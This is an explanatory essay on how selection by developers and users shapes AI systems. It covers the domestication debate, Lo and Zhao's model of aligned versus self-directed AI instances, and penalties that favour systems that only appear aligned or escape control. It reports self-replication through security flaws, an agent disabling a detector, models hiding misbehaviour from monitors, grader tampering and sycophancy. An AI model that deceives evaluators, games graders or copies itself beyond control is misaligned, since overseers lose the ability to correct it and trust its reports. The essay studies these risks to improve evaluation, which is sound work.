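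The two philosophers acknowledge limits to the reply. Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal. The philosophers also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Competition can even make products safer. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, gives the example of aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. In terms of the two-type model, aviation has a high outcome weight because crashes are public, whereas a chatbot's bad advice can go unnoticed.

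### The exchange over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. They fear that AI development is moving toward ecosystem scenarios. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, their main recommendation is central human control over AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete".

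Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes up the objections one at a time. The first concerns open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think that so many selectors make this look more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do the selecting. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and when selectors want different things, their products are less likely to evolve in the same direction.

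A second objection is that selection happens at several stages. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry concedes that this can do harm, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, but attributes the harm to human intentions, not blind evolution.

Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers breed animals for traits that have little to do with control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which could undermine control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But in chess the score is the objective, since a program that wins by the rules has done what its users wanted. Chess therefore cannot show what stronger selection does when the two differ.

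In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They also say that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because evaluators of complex systems can judge only behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is "probably true, and not without risk", and adds that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on the same point: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

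In another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose judging which scenario applies by checking whether a deployed system can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variants, face selection, and act on the outside world through tools such as browsers or cloud accounts. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, including prompts, memories, merges and reward models. Such records would also help a developer apply the Price equation to its past selection.

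### Breeding for the wrong trait

None of this settles whether selection favors competent pursuit of the wrong objective. In the two-type model, people make every copying decision and neither type of agent cares about its own survival, yet fixed-proxy agents still spread when the outcome weight is below the threshold. OpenAI had complete control over which version of GPT-4o to release, and it released the flattering version, HH.

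In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues against fears of selfish AI. People keep technologies that satisfy their preferences, Heylighen argues, so selection makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant. The danger Heylighen sees is that a chatbot confirms its users' unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs. This supports Boudry and Friederich on selfishness, but it also describes the spread of a proxy. Heylighen equates being useful with satisfying users' preferences, but the two are the same only if users can judge what they get.

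The same essay explains how natural selection corrects the proxies animals rely on. Bitterness is a proxy for poison, so an animal can spit out a bitter berry before it does any damage. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they reject harmful choices that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. They make mistakes, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but natural selection removes animals whose tastes systematically mislead them, because poison kills them however it tastes. A chatbot that pleases its users but misleads them faces no such correction if its developer copies whatever pleases users. Human selection can therefore be worse than blind selection at exposing a bad proxy.

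Boudry gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of a domesticated system because people set its benchmarks. But one of its agents maximized its score, which people had also set, by disabling the detector for faked tool use.

Hendrycks's lawbreaking agent fits this description better than it fits selfishness. It breaks rules to make money for its company, so an owner who looks only at profit would call it obedient. Hendrycks's mechanism, in which agents with weaker limits succeed more, could therefore operate in fully domesticated AI. Whether it does depends on what the people who copy the AI can see and reward.

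### When helping people earns more copies

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model that dependence directly. Their population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. An instance can take an aligned action, which provides a service to people and uses up some of its resources, or a self-directed action, which puts everything into making more copies. People may respond by rewarding instances in normal times or by restoring them after a failure. The model uses these quantities:

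- m is the number of successors a self-directed instance gets in a normal generation, before any reward.
- c is the fraction of those successors that an aligned instance gives up.
- B is the reward people give, as a fraction of m.
- s is the chance that people reward or restore an aligned instance. For a self-directed one, the chance is 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances. It is 0 if people respond at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

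In a normal generation, an aligned instance averages m(1 − c + sB) successors and a self-directed one averages m(1 + (1 − s)B). The aligned instance does at least as well if

rB ≥ c

Suppose an aligned instance gives up 10 percent of its successors (c = 0.1), the reward is worth 20 percent (B = 0.2), and people respond correctly 80 percent of the time (s = 0.8). Then r is 0.6 and rB is 0.12, which is more than c. Aligned instances get 1.06m successors and self-directed ones 1.04m, so selection favors full alignment. If accuracy drops to 70 percent, rB falls to 0.08, which is less than c. Aligned instances then get 1.04m successors and self-directed ones 1.06m, so selection favors the self-directed instances.

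Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative spreads if the benefit times the relatedness exceeds the cost. In their comparison, accuracy replaces relatedness. General gratitude toward AI would not be enough, because if aligned systems make people richer and people then support all AI systems equally, the self-directed ones benefit too without giving anything up.

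Alignment can survive even without rewards in normal times, as insurance. Copies that share weights or infrastructure can all fail together, and people may then preferentially restore the ones that helped them. Let p be the chance of such a shock in any generation. After a shock, each instance gets h_A successors through the lineage's own means of recovery, and people add h_H to those they restore. If B = 0 and s is above 0.5, the lineage that grows fastest takes the aligned action in a share f* of cases:

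f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get through people's mistakes, and the third subtracts the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

f* is 0.5 when shocks occur in 5 percent of generations, c = 0.1, accuracy is perfect and there is no self-recovery. A lineage that never helped anyone would end at the first shock, while a fully aligned one would give up 10 percent of its successors in every normal generation. A mixture grows faster than either, for the same reason as the lineages that matched their behavior to the odds did. The next table gives f* for other values of accuracy and self-recovery.

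| Accuracy (s) | No self-recovery | Self-recovery at 20% of what people provide | Self-recovery at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture depends on copies choosing independently. If all copies of a model act alike in each generation, the best lineage is either fully aligned or fully self-directed. With perfect accuracy and the same p and c, selection then favors alignment only if self-recovery is below about 16 percent of what people provide, compared with 53 percent for independent copies.

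Lo and Zhao also use "alignment" to refer only to behavior. They do not model what an AI system is trying to achieve, so a fixed-proxy agent counts as aligned as long as its proxy happens to produce the service.

### How the incentive disappears

The model assumes that s is at least 0.5, so people are never worse than chance at telling which systems help them. They may be worse than chance for some services, as the higher ratings for flattery in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues suggest. If s is below 0.5, r is negative and the aligned action loses in every generation, with or without a shock. Larger rewards then increase the lead of self-directed instances. At s = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the lead is 0.14m when B is 0.2 and 0.18m when B is 0.4.

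Self-recovery can also displace alignment abruptly. Lo and Zhao let a lineage invest part of its normal output in its own backups, and selection then favors whichever protection provides more recovery per unit of output given up. With the same p and c, 95 percent accuracy and h_H = 1, alignment provides 9 units. If backups provide less than that, the fastest-growing lineage is aligned in 45 percent of cases and builds no backups. If they provide more, the aligned share drops to zero. The lineage gives up about 4.5 percent of its output in both cases, but people get no benefit from the share spent on backups.

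Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited amount of alignment in total, each copy gets less as the number of copies grows. If the AI population can also grow without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently, no matter how accurately people judge the systems.

Judging AI behavior also takes effort. Lo and Zhao consider a population in which some people evaluate the behavior before responding and others respond at random. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, evaluators alone bear the burden of judging, and their share of the population falls toward zero. If evaluators keep part of the benefit, they can persist, but only above a critical mass. With p = 0.05, c = 0.1 and no self-recovery, any alignment requires an average accuracy above 74 percent. If evaluators are right 95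 percent of the time, they must make up more than 54 percent of the population to reach that average.

These two types of people inherit their behavior, so the mathematics describes change over human generations. Users and companies can change their habits much faster, and they can set up institutions to do the evaluating for them. The free-rider problem still occurs in ordinary life, since a customer who relies on other people's reviews has little reason to write one.

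In the full model, selection can also favor an aligned share that is above zero but below what people need. Aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity shrinks it, more strongly as AI becomes more abundant. In one simulated setting where AI could recover by itself, the same starting conditions led to lasting human growth in 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. Early shocks helped people because they slowed the growth of AI while human capacity to restore it was still increasing. When AI systems depend entirely on people for recovery, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse first. All these thresholds depend on quantities that nobody has measured, and population growth is a crude measure of human welfare.

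### Penalties that are too strong

People could instead punish self-directed systems by restricting their deployment or computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under a penalty π, the fraction of successors that a system loses if people judge it to be self-directed. These judgments are wrong with probability ε. For simplicity, this part of the model leaves out shocks and rewards.

| Type | What it does | Successors, relative to m |
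|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Ignores the penalty | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Provides the service | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Only appears aligned | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Copies itself outside human control | 1 − c_E |

Let c = 0.1, ε = 0.1, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.2, where c_D and c_E are the fractions of successors that systems give up to deceive evaluators and to escape them. A penalty of 0.1 is too weak to stop self-directed systems from spreading. At 0.3, compliant systems do best, with 0.873 against 0.850 for display systems. At 0.9, compliant systems fall to 0.819, because evaluators wrongly punish one in ten of them and the penalty is now severe. Display systems then take over, because they avoid the penalty entirely and stay at 0.850.

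Compliance wins only if the penalty is above c/(1 − 2ε + cε) and below (c_min − c)/(ε(1 − c)), where c_min is the smaller of c_D and c_E. The range depends heavily on how often evaluators are wrong:

| Evaluators' error rate | Penalties that favor compliance |
|---|---|
| 5% | Anything above 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 30% | None |

Stronger punishment is therefore a poor substitute for better evaluation. Müller and colleagues make a similar point about antibiotics, noting that incomplete treatment promotes resistant bacteria. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models hid the misbehavior. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

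A fixed-proxy agent is an especially difficult case. If its proxy is the evaluation itself, it appears aligned without extra effort, so c_D is zero. No penalty can then make the compliant type win, because the display type never loses successors.

Penalties can also have less lasting effect than they seem to. Once people stop controlling deployment, the population moves toward whatever share of alignment their remaining responses favor. Past control affects the starting point and which types remain, but not the direction of selection. Suppose people then respond at random and fully aligned systems have 5 percent fewer successors than self-directed ones. After 50 generations without shocks, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of its starting value. With two training cycles a year, that would take 25 years.

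If control had eliminated every self-directed type, the population would settle on the least aligned remaining type until a new variant appeared. If control had instead favored display, little alignment would remain to be lost. Lo and Zhao conclude that people should learn to target their rewards before they lose control of copying, because aligned types may otherwise become too rare to recover quickly.

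### Competition between groups

Selection between groups can favor traits that lose within each group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who use AI for creative work. The competitors in its model are ways of using AI, not AI systems. *Complement* users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while *substitute* users let AI produce most of the output.

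Each person tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. Learners typically fall short by an error α, but results vary with a spread of β, so a few surpass the person they learned from and become the next generation's example. Using AI as a complement or as a substitute reduces both the error and the spread, and substitution reduces them more. In one comparison, complement use cut the error by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while substitution cut both by half. Groups that adopted substitution were ahead at first, but groups that adopted complement use overtook them after 18 generations.

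This is because an individual's success depends on the average result, while a group's progress depends on its best one. In the model's distribution, the average learner's result differs from that of the person they copied by 0.577β − α, and the best of n learners' results differs by about (ln n + 0.577)β − α. The table shows these values for a group of 1,000, with α = 5 and β = 1 chosen for illustration.

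| | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Within a group, everyone learns from the same leader, so substitute users are more skilled on average and others copy their habits. But the leader improves by only 1.2 units per generation instead of 3.1. Zhong and colleagues put the average skills into a replicator equation and found that only substitution survives in a single mixed population. Visible skill is a proxy here, and it does not measure what each person's way of working contributes to the group's future.

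Competition between groups can favor complement users. The researchers divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups: one without AI, one with 10 percent complement users and one with 10 percent substitute users. In one run, 85 percent of the copying of AI habits was restricted to people's own groups, and complement use spread to all three. When anyone could learn from anyone, substitution became dominant instead. Across 100 runs with different settings, complement use came to dominate only when the restricted share was above about 90 percent. Some copying between groups is still needed, because otherwise a successful habit could never leave its group.

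Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence supports the basic model, and that AI might speed up learning enough to offset the loss of variety. They still recommend preserving organizational boundaries and training more varied, specialized models.

Boundaries that strong would be hard to maintain among AI developers. Boudry and Friederich list copying between lineages as one reason that AI development is not very Darwinian, and the same copying weakens selection between groups. If a more flattering chatbot gains users this month, other companies can imitate it long before a company with a more honest product sees any lasting advantage. Someone must also judge the groups by a better measure than the one used inside them, as with the proposal to reward groups of scientists.

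### Which levers have support

Of the possible remedies, accurate evaluation has the widest support in these models, because it determines how well the others work. Rearranging Lo and Zhao's condition gives the smallest reward that favors full alignment, B = c/(2s − 1), where c is what the aligned system gives up and s is the accuracy of evaluation. The reward has to be about 1.1 times c at 95 percent accuracy, twice c at 75 percent, and ten times c at 55 percent. At 50 percent or below, no reward is large enough.

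The objective criteria that Harris recommends raise s only if they measure the service people want. New test questions do little if the scoring stays the same.

Two models support tying rewards to outcomes. In the two-type model, such rewards raise the outcome weight, and in the coevolution model, they let people respond to whether a system actually helped. They also keep working after deployment restrictions end, as long as people can still grant or withhold something that AI systems need. A developer could apply both results by delaying part of the reward until the outcome is known. The delay would slow each round of selection, which a company racing its competitors might not accept.

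Support for competition between groups is weaker and comes from a model of human learning. Such competition requires strong boundaries between groups, as well as patience. In practice, it may be most useful for preserving variety, so that developers still have revising agents to copy if their measures improve.

Every remedy that relies on evaluation still has a free-rider problem. A company that audits the systems it buys and publishes the results helps competitors that paid for no audits. If it keeps the results private, the advantage over competitors makes auditing worthwhile, but other buyers still reward systems almost at random. The average accuracy that selection responds to therefore stays low. Buyers could avoid this by jointly funding an evaluator, but its mistakes would affect every system they buy, so it would need audits of its own.
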